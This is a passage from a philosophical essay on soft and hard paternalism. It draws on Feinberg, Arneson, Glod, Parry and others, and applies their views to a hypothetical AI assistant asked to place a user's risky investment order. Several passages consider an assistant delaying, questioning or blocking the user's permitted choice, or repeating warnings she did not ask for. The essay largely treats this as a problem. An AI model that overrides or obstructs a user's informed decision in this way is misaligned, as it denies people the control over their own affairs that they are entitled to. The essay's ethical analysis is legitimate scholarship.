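| Unreasonable risk | Smoking: only hard paternalism permits interference | Speeding on an empty private road while drunk: both views permit interference |

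Feinberg thinks it is unreasonable to smoke or to leave a seat belt off. But he notes that thousands of rational people disagree, because they weigh pleasure, inconvenience and danger differently. If the state stopped them for weighing these differently, it would be replacing their judgment of what is worthwhile with its own.

Feinberg bases this view on personal sovereignty, a person's right to decide about his own life whether or not he decides wisely. Even if someone endangers his life by his own rashness, Feinberg writes, "it belongs to him and to no one else". Stick (1988), in *Book Review*, finds this the least convincing part of the book. Feinberg models the right on the sovereignty of nations, and Stick replies that individuals depend on one another far more than nations do, and that national sovereignty is not an attractive moral ideal anyway. This weakens the analogy, but someone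 can reject the analogy and still accept that a person's life is his own to risk.

An unreasonable choice can still be evidence that a person's mind is impaired. If a man starts to cut off his arm with a power saw to cure an infected finger, onlookers may well suspect impairment, but they then have to look for other evidence of it. Otherwise they would be arguing in a circle, inferring that he is ill from his choice and then setting the choice aside because he is ill. Feinberg's requirement of other evidence answers Mill's complaint that courts treated odd habits as proof of insanity.

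A person may also take an unreasonable risk because she does not know of a safer way to get what she wants. This ignorance makes her choice less voluntary, so someone who knows of a safer way may stop her to tell her about it. If she still prefers the dangerous way, even for reasons she cannot explain, Feinberg would let her go ahead, unless her preference is so bizarre that it suggests insanity.

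People sometimes act against their own better judgment, as when a smoker lights another cigarette although he believes he shouldn't and nothing seems to compel him. Feinberg is inclined to count many such acts as voluntary, so others may not force the smoker to stop. But the smoker may ask them in advance to stop him, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. Soft paternalism therefore allows an assistant to follow the investor's January instruction to block her impulsive trades, but not to impose such a block on a user who never asked for one.

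### The man with the axe

If a policeman sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand, Feinberg thinks the policeman, or anybody else, may use force to stop him before learning anything about his reasons. So few people in a normal state of mind would choose this that the policeman may presume Doe has not truly chosen it. Doe may be deluded, drugged or acting under a threat.

The presumption justifies stopping Doe only until somebody has found out whether he is calm, competent and free, and still wants to lose the hand. If so, whoever stopped him must let him go. Feinberg imagines an official tribunal for such cases, which would apply stricter standards of evidence where the presumption is stronger and the harm more serious. The tribunal would decide whether the choice was Doe's own, not whether it was wise. Any reason Doe offered, even a bad one, would count in his favour if it made the act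 easier to understand.

Feinberg's views on this procedure changed. In *Social Philosophy*, where he reprinted the 1971 article, he first says that Doe must prove his case and then wonders whether that is too much to expect. By 1986 he thought that demanding proof from Doe was "a dubious compliment to Doe's autonomy", and he wanted the tribunal to investigate the facts.

He also became more cautious about presuming that suicide is nonvoluntary. In 1971 he held that others should always presume a wish to die is nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. In *Harm to Self* he says that people kill themselves for such varied reasons that the bare intention probably supports no presumption either way. Onlookers may still step in and inquire, because death is grave and permanent. He now finds a clear presumption of nonvoluntariness in only two kinds of case. One is self-injury that psychiatrists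 recognize as a symptom of psychosis, such as self-blinding. The other is an act that people usually do by mistake, such as eating arsenic or walking onto an unsafe bridge.

The investor's plan belongs in neither group. Many people deliberately put too much of their money into one company. A developer who wanted its assistant to question the investor would have to rely on the size of the possible loss rather than on a presumption that nobody would choose such a plan.

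Feinberg would sometimes let others restrain a person who has already understood a warning, to find out whether his choice is voluntary enough. He imagines a skater heading for thin ice, past a red flag. An onlooker asks whether he understands the flag, and the skater says that he does but wants to skate there "because it is so pretty". Feinberg would let the onlooker hold him by force on suspicion that he is deranged. If independent tests later show that he is only foolish and eccentric, he must be released. Mill would probably have let him go as soon as he said that he understood the flag.

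Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a variant of Mill's bridge to explain soft paternalism. An onlooker cannot communicate the danger to a traveller who speaks only Japanese. She may hold him back by force to find out whether he knows that the bridge is damaged. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, she must let him.

Unlike Mill's onlooker, Dworkin's may have plenty of time but no way to ask the traveller whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. She should hold him until she finds a way, which might mean fetching an interpreter or pointing at the broken planks. An AI assistant can usually overcome a language barrier itself. If a user with little English answers "yes, yes" to a warning, the assistant can repeat the warning in the user's own language before acting.

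Dworkin describes soft paternalism as permitting interference only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowingly. Feinberg would also let the onlooker keep holding the Japanese traveller if she found out that he was delirious.

### Dr. Doe and Mr. Roe

Feinberg tests his view on the case of a patient, Richard Roe, who asks a doctor to prescribe a drug. The doctor refuses because the drug will harm Roe, or is very likely to. Feinberg imagines three different replies from Roe.

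In one version, Roe says the doctor is mistaken and the drug is harmless. Feinberg thinks the state should back the doctor. What a drug does to the body is a question of fact, and on such questions a layman who disagrees with a physician is probably wrong. If Roe takes a harmful drug believing it is harmless, he has not chosen to harm himself, just as the diner did not choose to eat arsenic.

In another case, Roe says he wants the harm. He knows the facts, so ignorance can't justify stopping him. But his wish is so strange that others may suspect impairment and look for signs of derangement, severe depression or agitation. If they find none, and no spouse or family needs protection, the state may not restrain him any further.

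In the last version, Roe accepts that the drug may harm him but expects so much pleasure that he thinks it worth the risk. Feinberg calls this case the "litmus test" for telling a liberal from a paternalist. Roe may be a convinced hedonist who prefers a short, intensely pleasant life to a long, dull one. Feinberg thinks a state that claimed the power to declare such a philosophy sick would inevitably misuse that power.

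Whether others could again presume impairment depends on the drug. If it gave an hour of mild euphoria followed by a violent death, Roe's choice would be unreasonable enough to justify that presumption. If it resembled tobacco, which may kill after twenty or thirty years, they could not presume impairment, because many normal people accept that kind of risk. The state could then keep reminding users of the dangers, "with no softening of the gory details", and might tax the drug to make it less attractive, but could not ban it. Feinberg allows the state more here than Mill, who objected to taxing alcohol for that purpose.

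The investor's "go ahead" could mean any of Roe's replies. She might believe the company cannot fail, want to be rid of her money, or think the chance of wealth is worth the risk. On Feinberg's view, an assistant should not treat these reasons alike, because they bear on whether her choice is voluntary enough. A short question about why she wants the shares would often reveal her reason.

### The traveller who does not believe the warning

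Mill does not say what the onlooker should do if the traveller refuses to believe her warning. Feinberg treats this case like Roe's claim that the drug is harmless. In his example, a policeman watches a man read a sign saying that the bridge is unsafe and then step onto it anyway. When the policeman shouts a warning, the man answers that it is a lie, perhaps "a capitalist plot", and that only the bridge's collapse will persuade him. Feinberg thinks the policeman may stop him because the man, though stubborn and unreasonable, has not chosen to fall onto the rocks.

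Feinberg is arguing against Arneson, who held in earlier writing on Mill that people have a right to make their own mistakes. On that view, a mistake is the traveller's own if he had a fair chance to avoid it, so nobody may stop him once the bridge has a clear warning sign. Feinberg agrees that the traveller is to blame for his error, but thinks death is an excessive punishment for stubbornness and that letting him die is an odd way to respect his autonomy. Feinberg would let the traveller cross if he accepted the facts and had a purpose of his own for taking the risk.

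I think Feinberg has the stronger argument when the bridge is certain to fall. Awkwardly, though, a rule that usually permits a brief delay would permit an indefinite one when a man understands the warning but rejects it. The policeman can release Dworkin's Japanese traveller once an interpreter arrives, but he would have to hold this man, or close the bridge, for as long as the man disbelieved the warning. The man could also get across by pretending to believe it and saying that he wanted to cross anyway.

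### How far to defer to experts

If disagreeing with an expert always made a choice nonvoluntary, soft paternalism would protect very few imprudent people from interference, since most of them have some fact wrong. Smokers tend to think they will be among the lucky ones, and investors tend to think their company will be the one that triples in value. Arneson objected that on Feinberg's account, any act based on a mistaken judgment about means would be nonvoluntary to that extent. Feinberg replies that there are limits to what experts can settle.

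Doctors can settle facts but not values. Feinberg imagines a mystic who takes a drug to have grand trances and regards his physical health as a distraction. A doctor can tell him that the drug damages his liver, but she has no special authority to say that his liver matters more than his trances.

Their knowledge must also come close to certainty. Feinberg contrasts Mr. Roe with a Dr. Roe, a distinguished biochemist whose own experiments suggest that the drug is safe. If the only case against it is the best opinion of a cautious government laboratory, Dr. Roe has a right to act on his own view, even if it later proves wrong. Similarly, Feinberg would let others stop a man from jumping off a tall building with cloth-wrapped iron wings strapped to his arms, because they know he will fall. But he would let a Dr. Brink try the plastic wings he has spent ten years developing, because nobody knows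 whether they will work, though most of his colleagues doubt it.

Feinberg points out that if every false belief about consequences made a choice nonvoluntary, every losing bet would have been nonvoluntary. So the investor's hope that her company will triple in value does not make her choice less voluntary, even if the assistant has a gloomier and better-founded forecast. It would be different if she believed that the government insured the shares, or refused to believe that a court had declared the company bankrupt that morning. The assistant can check those facts, and if she is wrong about them, she is not taking the risk she thinks she is.

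These limits are fairly clear, but Feinberg weakens them when he discusses heroin. He says that a user who knows heroin is addictive, but falsely believes he won't become addicted, has not chosen voluntarily enough. Even a user who knows all the risks might fall short if he has only a "dim cognitive awareness" of them and has not taken them to heart. Feinberg suggests that talking to advanced addicts might help. If the user still wants the drug once he fully appreciates the dangers, others must accept his choice. But many people who smoke, ride motorcycles or gamble know the risks without taking them to heart. If that were enough to make a choice nonvoluntary, a soft paternalist could interfere almost as often as a hard one. It seems safer to confine the exception to checkable facts on which the evidence is close to certain. An assistant that followed the looser standard could keep asking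 the investor whether she had taken the danger to heart, whatever she answered.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

In the 1986 book, Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary the more probable and serious the harm it risks. It must also be more voluntary if the harm is permanent, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. If a man is about to put cherry jam on his toast thinking that it is strawberry, others may tell him but may not grab his arm. If a drunk is about to leap into a shallow, icy pond that he thinks is warm, others should warn him. If he is about to leap into a stream deep enough to drown in, they should stop him and question him carefully.

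In symbols, let *v* be how voluntary a choice is and *t* the level it has to reach. Others must leave the choice alone if

*v* ≥ *t*,

and *t* rises with the probability, seriousness and permanence of the harm. Feinberg doubts that anyone could measure voluntariness so exactly, but the symbols make it easier to see what he leaves out. The value of the person's goal does not affect *t*. If onlookers raised the requirement because they thought the goal was not worth the risk, Feinberg says, they would be compromising with hard paternalism.

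Feinberg's standard might protect a $50 bet but not a bet of someone's house, even if the two bettors are equally tired and equally well informed. The two choices are equally voluntary and only the harm is different, so one might think he has already compromised. He answers that soft paternalists try to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen to risk, rather than all harm or all nonvoluntary choices. When no harm is likely, they have no reason to look closely at the choice.

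That explains why nobody should interfere over jam, but I don't think it fully explains why the standard should keep rising. The danger of an irreversible mistake is a good reason to check more carefully whether the woman really wants to bet her house. It is a weaker reason to demand that she be calmer or better informed than other people who make up their own minds. Feinberg draws this distinction himself when he discusses the presumption, saying that statistics about what people normally choose are a reason for more careful inquiry but not, by themselves, for a higher standard of voluntariness. He could have said the same about grave harms. An assistant would then check more carefully that the investor understood a large order than a small one, but would not require her to be calmer or better informed.

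If the standard rises, it needs an upper limit. Hardly anyone's choice is perfectly voluntary, so requiring perfection for the largest risks would forbid people from taking them at all. Feinberg avoids this. If an aged patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness wished to die, he would require much less evidence of calm deliberation from her than from a depressed young man. He thinks death may be less of a harm to her, though it is equally permanent for both.

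Whether a choice counts as voluntary also depends on the background circumstances we judge it against. A prisoner with forty-one years left to serve may agree to a dangerous medical experiment in return for release after one more year. He had little choice by the standards of a free person, but given a prisoner's options he may have chosen voluntarily, as long as nobody threatened, drugged or misled him. Feinberg says the right background depends on why we are asking. An assistant faces a similar question when a user with crushing debts wants to make a risky investment. Her debts put pressure on her, but they are also part of the situation she must decide in, and blocking the investment would not remove them.

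### From criminal law to private conduct

Feinberg was writing about which acts the state may make criminal. He denied that soft paternalism could ever justify punishing people for endangering themselves nonvoluntarily. Its main use in criminal law is to protect rescuers, since stopping an apparently demented person from killing himself should not be a crime. Feinberg also applied it to civil measures, such as invalidating contracts and issuing temporary restraining orders.

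Feinberg's account of voluntariness applies easily to private conduct. Many of his examples involve private people, including the onlooker at the frozen lake and the bystander at the stunt. Like a court, a friend, a doctor or an assistant can ask whether someone knows the facts and is in a fit state to decide, and can stand aside if so. But his tribunal does not carry over to private conduct, because a private person who held somebody for a night while a panel looked into her state of mind would be taking on a power that Feinberg gives to public officials.

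Arneson finds it unclear how far Feinberg's ban on *hard* paternalism applies outside the criminal law. Feinberg accepts that a government may tax cigarettes partly for smokers' own good, to discourage them from smoking. As far as Arneson can see, he does not say whether a private person may lie to a friend about the dangers of smoking to deter her. Personal sovereignty appears to rule out more than criminal punishment. Arneson thinks it would forbid a man from restraining his suicidal brother by force, at least if the brother's choice was voluntary enough. But sovereignty over one's own life does not obviously include a right to other people's help. Feinberg concludes that the state may not forbid Roe to take the drug for pleasure, but it does not follow that Dr. Doe has to prescribe it.

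Some of Feinberg's reasons for limiting the criminal law are also weaker in other settings. He singles out the criminal law because it condemns and imprisons people, which an assistant doesn't do by asking an extra question. His worry about governments misusing their powers applies less to a single doctor whose patient can go to another one.

Feinberg also notes that a law usually has to be general, a problem that may matter more for assistants. A ban on a drug would apply to the mystic too, unless he could ask a special board for an exemption. A friend can make an exception for a mystic she knows well, but a developer that writes one rule for millions of users is more like a legislator. A user with unusual values therefore needs some way to show that she means what she says.

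## The view that even mistaken choices should stand

Feinberg protects a self-harming choice only if it is voluntary enough. Hard antipaternalists drop that condition. They hold that stopping a competent, uncoerced adult for her own good wrongs her, even if she is choosing in haste, in anger or on false beliefs.

A hard antipaternalist can still warn a diner who is about to sprinkle arsenic on his eggs that it is poison, because a warning leaves the diner free to go on. The view covers only competent adults, and Arneson points out that a person can be briefly incompetent, for example when extremely drunk. But anger, fatigue, hurry and ignorance normally leave a person competent, even though they all make a choice less voluntary on Feinberg's scale.

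Arneson thinks Feinberg dismissed this view too quickly. His example is a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a winding road in fog. (Suppose the road is otherwise empty.) Feinberg could say the decision was not voluntary enough because it was too hasty. But the man may always have made decisions this way, and may stand by this one even if he crashes. If somebody took his keys, he might protest that it is his life and no one else's, which is almost what Feinberg says on behalf of people who choose carefully.

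The example gives a good reason to protect rash choices, but a weaker reason to protect choices based on false beliefs. The driver may be proud of his recklessness, but not of believing that a road washed away by a flood is still intact.

### A nation's right to mismanage its affairs

Arneson finds an argument that does cover false beliefs in Feinberg's comparison between a person and a sovereign nation. A nation may base its policies on "dreams and delusions rather than on facts and logic". If American troops crossed the border to stop the Mexican government from adopting domestic policies based on demonstrably false theories, they would violate Mexico's right to govern itself. If a person's sovereignty is like a nation's, a person's ignorance doesn't justify interfering with them either.

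This is a strong reply to Feinberg, since he chose the comparison, but a weaker argument for hard antipaternalism. Invading armies kill people and often serve the invader's interests, and these reasons to forbid invasion don't apply to holding a stranger back by the arm. A closer parallel to Mill's bridge would be a ferry that a government has unknowingly sent towards a minefield. If a neighbouring country's coastguard blocked the ferry while it radioed a warning, few governments would complain about their sovereignty.

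Arneson also describes Feinberg as fighting on two fronts. Feinberg can't make the natural objection to hard antipaternalism, that it lets people ruin themselves for no good reason, because he would let them do so too if they chose voluntarily enough. He has to maintain that others may stop a choice just below the required level of voluntariness but must allow a nearly identical one just above it. Hard antipaternalists have a version of the same problem, because they would let others protect a man who is slightly too drunk to count as competent but forbid it once he had sobered up a little.

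### Arneson's 1980 defence of Mill

Arneson later became a hard paternalist, but in 1980 he defended something close to hard antipaternalism. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, he aims to show that Mill's ban, on its best interpretation, survives then-recent criticism and is more appealing than what Dworkin and Feinberg proposed in its place.

Dworkin had argued that others may sometimes restrict a person's liberty to improve his ability to lead a rationally ordered life. Arneson answers by distinguishing freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make one's own voluntary self-regarding choices and take responsibility for the results. An assistant that blocked the investor's order might increase her freedom, since she would still have her savings to spend next year. But it would reduce her autonomy, because it would have made the decision for her. If Mill's ban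 protects autonomy, the prospect of more freedom later does not justify breaking the ban.

The distinction between autonomy and freedom creates a problem for Mill's view of the slavery contract. A man who sells himself uses his autonomy to give up his freedom. Mill would void the contract to protect the man's future freedom, but that looks like a reason the ban on paternalism should exclude.

*Mill versus Paternalism* argues against Feinberg that a strict test of voluntariness turns into a test of rationality. Suppose a choice counts as voluntary only if the chooser is calm and well informed and has thought the matter through. People in that condition seldom do anything very foolish. So whenever someone does act foolishly, an observer can probably find a lapse of attention or a strong emotion and call the choice nonvoluntary. The test would then permit interference whenever people acted against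 their own interests, the result Feinberg wanted to avoid.

The charge is a fair criticism of the standard Feinberg set in 1971. It is less fair to the lower standard in *Harm to Self*, though his remarks there about heroin users show how easily one can return to the stricter test.

Arneson's definition of autonomy also contains the word "voluntary", so he too needs a test of voluntariness, though a laxer one. He has since said that he defended the position "not very consistently or successfully".

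### The freedom to fail

In *Why It's Ok to Make Bad Choices*, the libertarian writer Glod (2020) argues that some people may want, and deserve, the freedom to make truly bad choices, because they can act responsibly only if they have it. He accepts that people sometimes act against their own values, as when a smoker spends a lot of money trying to quit and still smokes. Many paternalists would step in to bring the smoker's conduct back into line with what he wants. Glod replies that people are responsible for correcting such lapses themselves (passage reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare, *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech*, 2023).

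Glod, in *Why Libertarians Should Reject State Paternalism*, supports this view with a thought experiment. He imagines a "Morality Machine" that forces everyone to do the right thing. If a man feels too lazy to drive a friend to the airport as he promised, the machine makes him do it. Glod expects the friend would not much like benefiting from a forced good deed. A "Prudence Machine" would do the same for decisions about one's own life, making people exercise, save and go to bed on time. Glod thinks many people would refuse it even if it never made a mistake, because they want credit for running their lives well and can't have it unless they could have failed. He compares them to a novelist who would be offended if an editor rewrote his book uninvited and published it, even if the changes greatly improved it.

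Glod also doubts that outsiders can tell a lapse from a change of mind, because a new preference looks like a mistake at first. Someone who breaks his diet on Friday may be weak-willed, or he may be celebrating a good week that he could not have foreseen when he made his resolution on Monday.

But Glod admits that some people would rather be protected from their own bad decisions than be free to fail, and he has no objection if they sign up for that protection. In *Why Opposition to State Paternalism Matters* he mentions that he uses a financial adviser, whom nobody forced on him and whom he can dismiss at any time. He thinks that imposing protection even on people who have never considered the question would violate their freedom of conscience. This is harder to accept, because if a man has no view about who should make his decisions, saving him from a bad one does not obviously override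 any conviction of his.

The argument from responsibility is also weakest when a mistake would be fatal. A Prudence Machine that worked only when someone was about to die by accident would leave people nearly all their chances to fail, learn and take the credit. Glod would answer that people sometimes value an activity because it is dangerous, like a climber whose sense of himself depends on climbing without ropes. That answer is persuasive in the case of the climber, who knows he has no rope, but not in the case of someone who wrongly thinks he has one.

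Glod bases his case on free choice, which is close to what Arneson called autonomy in 1980. Glod himself uses "autonomy" to mean self-government, an achievement that takes years of practice. He avoids basing his case on autonomy in this sense because the nineteenth-century British philosopher T. H. Green used it to defend banning alcohol, arguing that drink hindered self-government.

### Forced warnings and judgments of competence

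In *Soft Paternalism*, Glod finds warnings less troubling than bans, but says that "coercively imposed warnings raise thornier issues". He says little about what these issues are and mostly discusses safety regulation, which is expensive to enforce and which companies may bend to their own advantage. He also notes that a full warning about a complicated product may run to many pages that few people would read. Private seals of approval and lawsuits against negligent sellers might often protect buyers as well.

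A more direct worry is that forced warnings burden people who already know the danger. A climber who has studied a cliff for a month gains nothing from a ranger who holds him by the arm and recites the death rate. The first warning to a stranger is easy to excuse because nobody can tell what he knows, but a fifth is harder to excuse. An assistant that made the investor read the same notice before every trade would fit badly with Glod's view, unless she could turn the notice off.

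Glod is just as wary of declaring people incompetent. Defenders of supervision sometimes argue that adults of low intelligence need help following a diet or a course of medicine. He replies that such a person may simply dislike the food or the side effects, as many clever people do, and asks whether she could opt out. This caution matters a great deal for hard antipaternalism, which protects every uncoerced choice by a competent adult. Anyone who wants to interfere therefore has a motive to dispute the adult's competence.

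### Parry: control over one's own good

Parry (2026), in *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*, gives a more exact account of what the interferer violates. People control how others may use their bodies and property. A patient's consent, for example, makes it permissible for a surgeon to cut her. Parry argues that competent people have a similar right to control how others use their *good*. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, explains that using someone's good means justifying an action by saying it would be good for that person. If a friend asks you for money and you are sure he will spend it on drugs, he can rule out his own welfare as your justification for refusing. You may still refuse because you need the money yourself.

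Sovereignty over one's life is a vague idea, and Parry specifies what it gives a person control over. Parry's account also explains cases that rights over body and property do not cover. In an earlier article, *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017), Parry describes Tony, a nutrition expert who knowingly prefers a shorter life full of chocolate. Sally, worried about his health, buys all the chocolate in every shop in his town. She hasn't touched Tony or anything he owns, but Parry thinks she has plainly acted wrongly.

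The comparison with property also gives hard antipaternalists a better argument than the comparison with nations does. A man's refusal to lend his car still counts even if his reason is silly or he is in a bad mood. Perhaps his refusal of a benefit should count too.

Parry's account leaves several kinds of interference open:

- People who cannot refuse: others may defend someone who is asleep, and doctors may treat an unconscious patient who has left no instructions against it.
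- Invalid refusals: Parry assumes that the person refusing has enough information, is not irrational and is not under coercion.
- The good of other people: if ten people are under attack and four of them refuse to be rescued, the benefit to the other six can still justify the rescue.

A small change of wording could matter for assistants. Parry (2024), in the abstract of a talk with the same title, says that others may not appeal to benefits "when we reject beneficial intervention". LSE's 2026 summary of the article instead describes people who try to benefit us "without adequately consulting our will". An assistant that quietly held the investor's order overnight might do nothing wrong under the first wording until she objected, but under the second it would probably wrong her from the start, since it had time to ask.

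### Van Oosterum's objections

Van Oosterum, responding to Parry's earlier work, first objects that the account is too strict. Parry treats a competent refusal as taking the benefit out of consideration, so the size of the benefit makes no difference. If the refusal only gave others a weighty reason to stay away, a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

Van Oosterum borrows a case from Arneson to show what is wrong with this. Tom is a young adult who has missed out on a job, or on a rabbit he hoped to adopt, and wants to kill himself to express his disappointment. He is not mentally ill, and he knows that he would probably change his mind. His friends have pleaded with him without success. Van Oosterum thinks that others may stop him. On Parry's account, it seems they may not, because the justification for stopping Tom would be his own good, and he has competently ruled that out as a reason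 to intervene.

Parry might reply that stopping Tom would wrong him but still be right. If someone breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help a person hit by a car, they wrong the friend but act rightly. Van Oosterum answers that the promise-breaker can justify the wrong by the injured person's need, while Tom's rescuers can appeal only to Tom's own good. If they appealed to something else, such as his parents' grief, they would no longer be acting paternalistically.

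Van Oosterum reports two suggestions from Parry. The first is that using a person's good against his will could be a kind of trespass, even if that good can still help to justify the act. This fits the chocolate case well, since Sally needs no special justification for buying chocolate and her wrong must lie elsewhere. But people may sometimes trespass to prevent a disaster. If Tom's rescuers may do the same, others may sometimes override an informed and competent refusal, which is what hard paternalists believe. The second suggestion is that people can exclude only a certain quantity or proportion of their good, so Tom might be able to exclude a bad month but not the loss of his whole life. Van Oosterum thinks any such threshold would be hard to set without being arbitrary.

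The second objection is that it is unclear how reasons could belong to anybody. The fact that a reason is *about* Tom's welfare doesn't show that he controls it as he controls his bicycle. This objection seems less serious. A client can keep a conversation with her lawyer out of court, however relevant it is, without owning the facts. Parry needs only a comparable authority over what others may cite. It is harder to say whether people have that authority when their lives are at stake, and Tom's case counts against their having it.

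### Can the view let the traveller fall?

Taken literally, hard antipaternalism would let Mill's traveller fall. He is a competent adult, nobody is coercing him, and he has chosen to cross on a false belief. But none of these three defences has to accept that result:

- On Arneson's early view, the mistake is not yet the traveller's own, because with no sign and no time for a shout he has had no fair chance to avoid it.
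- Glod accepts that an onlooker may stop the traveller for long enough to warn him, because she can presume that he doesn't want to risk a fatal fall.
- Parry's right comes into play when someone validly refuses help. The traveller has refused nothing, and if he shouted "let go" before he heard about the bridge, he would lack the information that a valid refusal needs.

A soft paternalist would also seize him, but the two views differ over what ends the interference. An onlooker who relies on presumed consent has to let go when the traveller understands the warning and says no. Otherwise she could go on presuming that he would agree if he were wiser, and that presumption would justify almost anything. Feinberg would let her hold on to the man who disbelieves the warning, and to the skater while somebody checks his state of mind. A hard antipaternalist would release both, unless they were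 already showing clear signs of incompetence.

Parry is harder to place. If a valid refusal must be well informed and not irrational, Parry's view would be a form of soft paternalism when others apply those conditions strictly, but a form of hard antipaternalism when they apply them as loosely as we do to a man who won't lend his car.

Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, changes Mill's example in a way that blocks most of these replies. The woman at the bridge wants to live. She is calm, intelligent and under no pressure, and she knows as much about the bridge's general condition as the onlookers do, but she has reached the wrong conclusion. The onlookers have studied the question more thoroughly and firmly believe that she will fall to her death. Grill thinks they should obviously stop her, but a view that excludes her own good as a reason for interfering would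 forbid it.

Grill is criticizing Feinberg, who could reply that a mistake about whether the bridge will hold makes her choice not voluntary enough. Hard antipaternalists can't give that reply. They would let the onlookers explain their reasoning, but if she listened and disagreed, they would have to let her cross.

A compromise would be to count a person's good at a discount instead of excluding it. Let *g* be the strength of the reason to save her, *l* the strength of the reason to respect her liberty, and *d* the fraction of *g* that counts. Others may stop her only if

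*d* × *g* > *l*.

Suppose *d* is one half and *l* is 4. If *g* is 10, they may stop her, because 5 is more than 4. If *g* is 6, they must let her go, because 3 is less than 4, although the reason to save her is still stronger. Grill thinks this gives the wrong answer too. A hard antipaternalist could object that Grill weighs her safety against her liberty, when the dispute is about whether her safety should be weighed at all. This reply is consistent but hard to believe when the onlookers are nearly certain and she is about to die.

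The view is more plausible for the investor. Nobody knows that her company will fail, and if it does, she will be poor but alive. Suppose she sends her order at midnight, still furious after a quarrel with her brother, and confirms that she knows she could lose everything. A soft paternalist might want the assistant to hold the order until morning, while a hard antipaternalist would want it to place the order at once.

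## The view that informed choices may sometimes be overridden

Suppose instead that the investor sends her order at ten in the morning, after a good night's sleep. She has read the company's accounts, she knows she could lose everything, and nobody is pressuring her. Feinberg and the hard antipaternalists would have the assistant place the order. A hard paternalist would not decide on the basis of her being calm and informed alone, and would also ask how much she stands to lose and how much stopping her would harm her. The answer may still be to let her go ahead, since losing control of the decision is itself a harm.

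Arneson defended Mill's ban in 1980 but took the hard paternalist's side in 2005. He claims only that paternalism can be acceptable and sometimes even required, not that it is generally good policy. As one step towards that conclusion, his 2005 essay argues that the attempts to rule out paternalism on principle all fail.

### Slight interference and great loss

Even the most important rights sometimes protect things of little value. The right to property covers a spare shirt button as well as a house. If a marksman shoots a man for practice as the man falls from a skyscraper, he violates the man's right not to be killed, even if the shot shortens the man's life by only two seconds. Arneson thinks the right to run one's own life also covers both trivial and serious cases. A seat belt law hardly affects a person's control over his life, while a theocracy that dictates nearly every important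 choice destroys it, though both are paternalistic.

A dispute about paternalism always sets a person's right to choose for himself against his own good, and the good at stake can be enormous. If the right must hold however slight the interference and however great the loss, nobody may delay a competent man for five seconds to save him from a foolish death. Arneson calls this kind of absolutism "fanaticism".

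Feinberg could fall back on a weaker right to make informed choices, one that normally takes priority but gives way when the stakes are extreme. This would avoid the charge of fanaticism, but it would concede to hard paternalists that informed choices may be overridden in the worst cases. Feinberg and the hard paternalists would then disagree only about how bad a case has to be.

Feinberg preferred to show that sensible laws which look paternalistic have some other justification. One of his examples is a law requiring people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. He points out that some walkers would otherwise wear brown without thinking of the danger, so their choice would not be voluntary enough. Wounded walkers would also need treatment in public hospitals, and a hunter who shot one would suffer for it.

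Arneson then imagines the same woods without any of these reasons. Every walker knows the danger, and some enjoy it. They must buy insurance that covers their treatment. The hunters are careful, and feel no guilt when an accident happens anyway. He still finds the law obviously sensible, because it saves the walkers. This will not persuade everyone, because once all the walkers know the risk and seek it out, they look rather like mountaineers, whom few people would force to stay at home.

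Arneson's argument gives the most support to an assistant's mildest steps. Answering one more question takes the investor ten seconds, and the investment could lose her all her savings. But slight interference adds up when a single assistant handles most of a person's affairs. If it questioned her about her lunch, her bedtime, her spending and her driving, each question would be as minor as having to wear a seat belt, but together they would amount to close supervision. A developer should therefore consider all the questions together when judging how slight the interference is.

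### What voluntary choice is worth

Arneson also thinks Feinberg expects too much of voluntariness. A lucky person can drift into a good career and a happy marriage without making a careful decision, while an unlucky one can think hard about every choice and meet disaster each time. Arneson sees voluntary choice as a tool for getting what is worthwhile in life, which people should set aside when it is not working.

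Feinberg could reply that he protects voluntary choices because they are the person's own, whether or not they turn out well. It then matters how much a person loses when they turn out badly, and Feinberg and Arneson disagree about what is good for people. Feinberg thinks a person's good depends on his basic desires. If someone wants above all to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, then counting them is good for him. Health and money are in nearly everyone's interest because nearly every plan requires them. If a person's good is no more than this, it is fairly easy to accept that his right to choose should outrank it. But Arneson believes that some lives are better than others, whatever the person wants. He agrees that a life spent under other people's orders would be bad, but thinks a "hard coercive shove" can occasionally turn someone away from something worse.

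Soft and hard paternalists also differ about regret. Suppose young people take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older smokers usually wish they had never started. As Arneson reads Feinberg, the young smokers have authority over their own futures, so their likely regret is no reason to stop them. A soft paternalist therefore cannot justify blocking the investor's order by predicting that she will be grateful next year, though a hard paternalist can if the prediction is sound.

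Arneson uses Tom, the young man who wants to kill himself over a lost job or a rabbit, to argue that Feinberg's theory leaves out a duty people have to make something worthwhile of their lives, for themselves or for others. In his view, a person is like a landowner who must look after the land and may not ruin it on a whim. Even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island and unable to help anyone else, would owe it to himself not to throw his life away for a frivolous reason.

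The duty is vague, and Arneson means it to be undemanding. A wide range of lives satisfies it, and coercion might be justified only when someone falls egregiously short. The duty also weakens as life has less to offer, so it does not forbid the suicide of a dying patient whose pain no drug can relieve. That explains why others may stop Tom but not the patient, a distinction Feinberg cannot draw if both choices are voluntary enough. The duty would not give anyone a reason to stop the investor, because a woman of 35 who loses her savings has not wasted her life.

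Edmundson (2005) replied on Feinberg's behalf in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*. Edmundson agrees that Arneson's proposal fits our intuitions about imaginary cases, but objects that it needs an "ideal-regarding" concept of interests, on which Tom's interests depend partly on an ideal of how people should live and not only on what Tom wants. Edmundson allows that this drawback may be acceptable, but thinks Feinberg saw its size as a powerful case against paternalism. The concept would let an official say that Tom's interests differ from everything he wants, and the official could then say the same about a hermit or a mountaineer. Arneson's duty is lax enough to spare both, but only while the people who apply it are as tolerant as he is.

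### Who pays for non-interference

Some people usually choose well, thanks to natural ability and a good upbringing, and others choose badly through no fault of their own. Arneson points out that a perfect chooser would gain almost nothing from paternalistic rules, while a poor chooser might gain a great deal over a lifetime. Soft paternalism would prevent some of the poor chooser's mistakes, but many would pass Feinberg's test, because a calm and informed choice can still be foolish.

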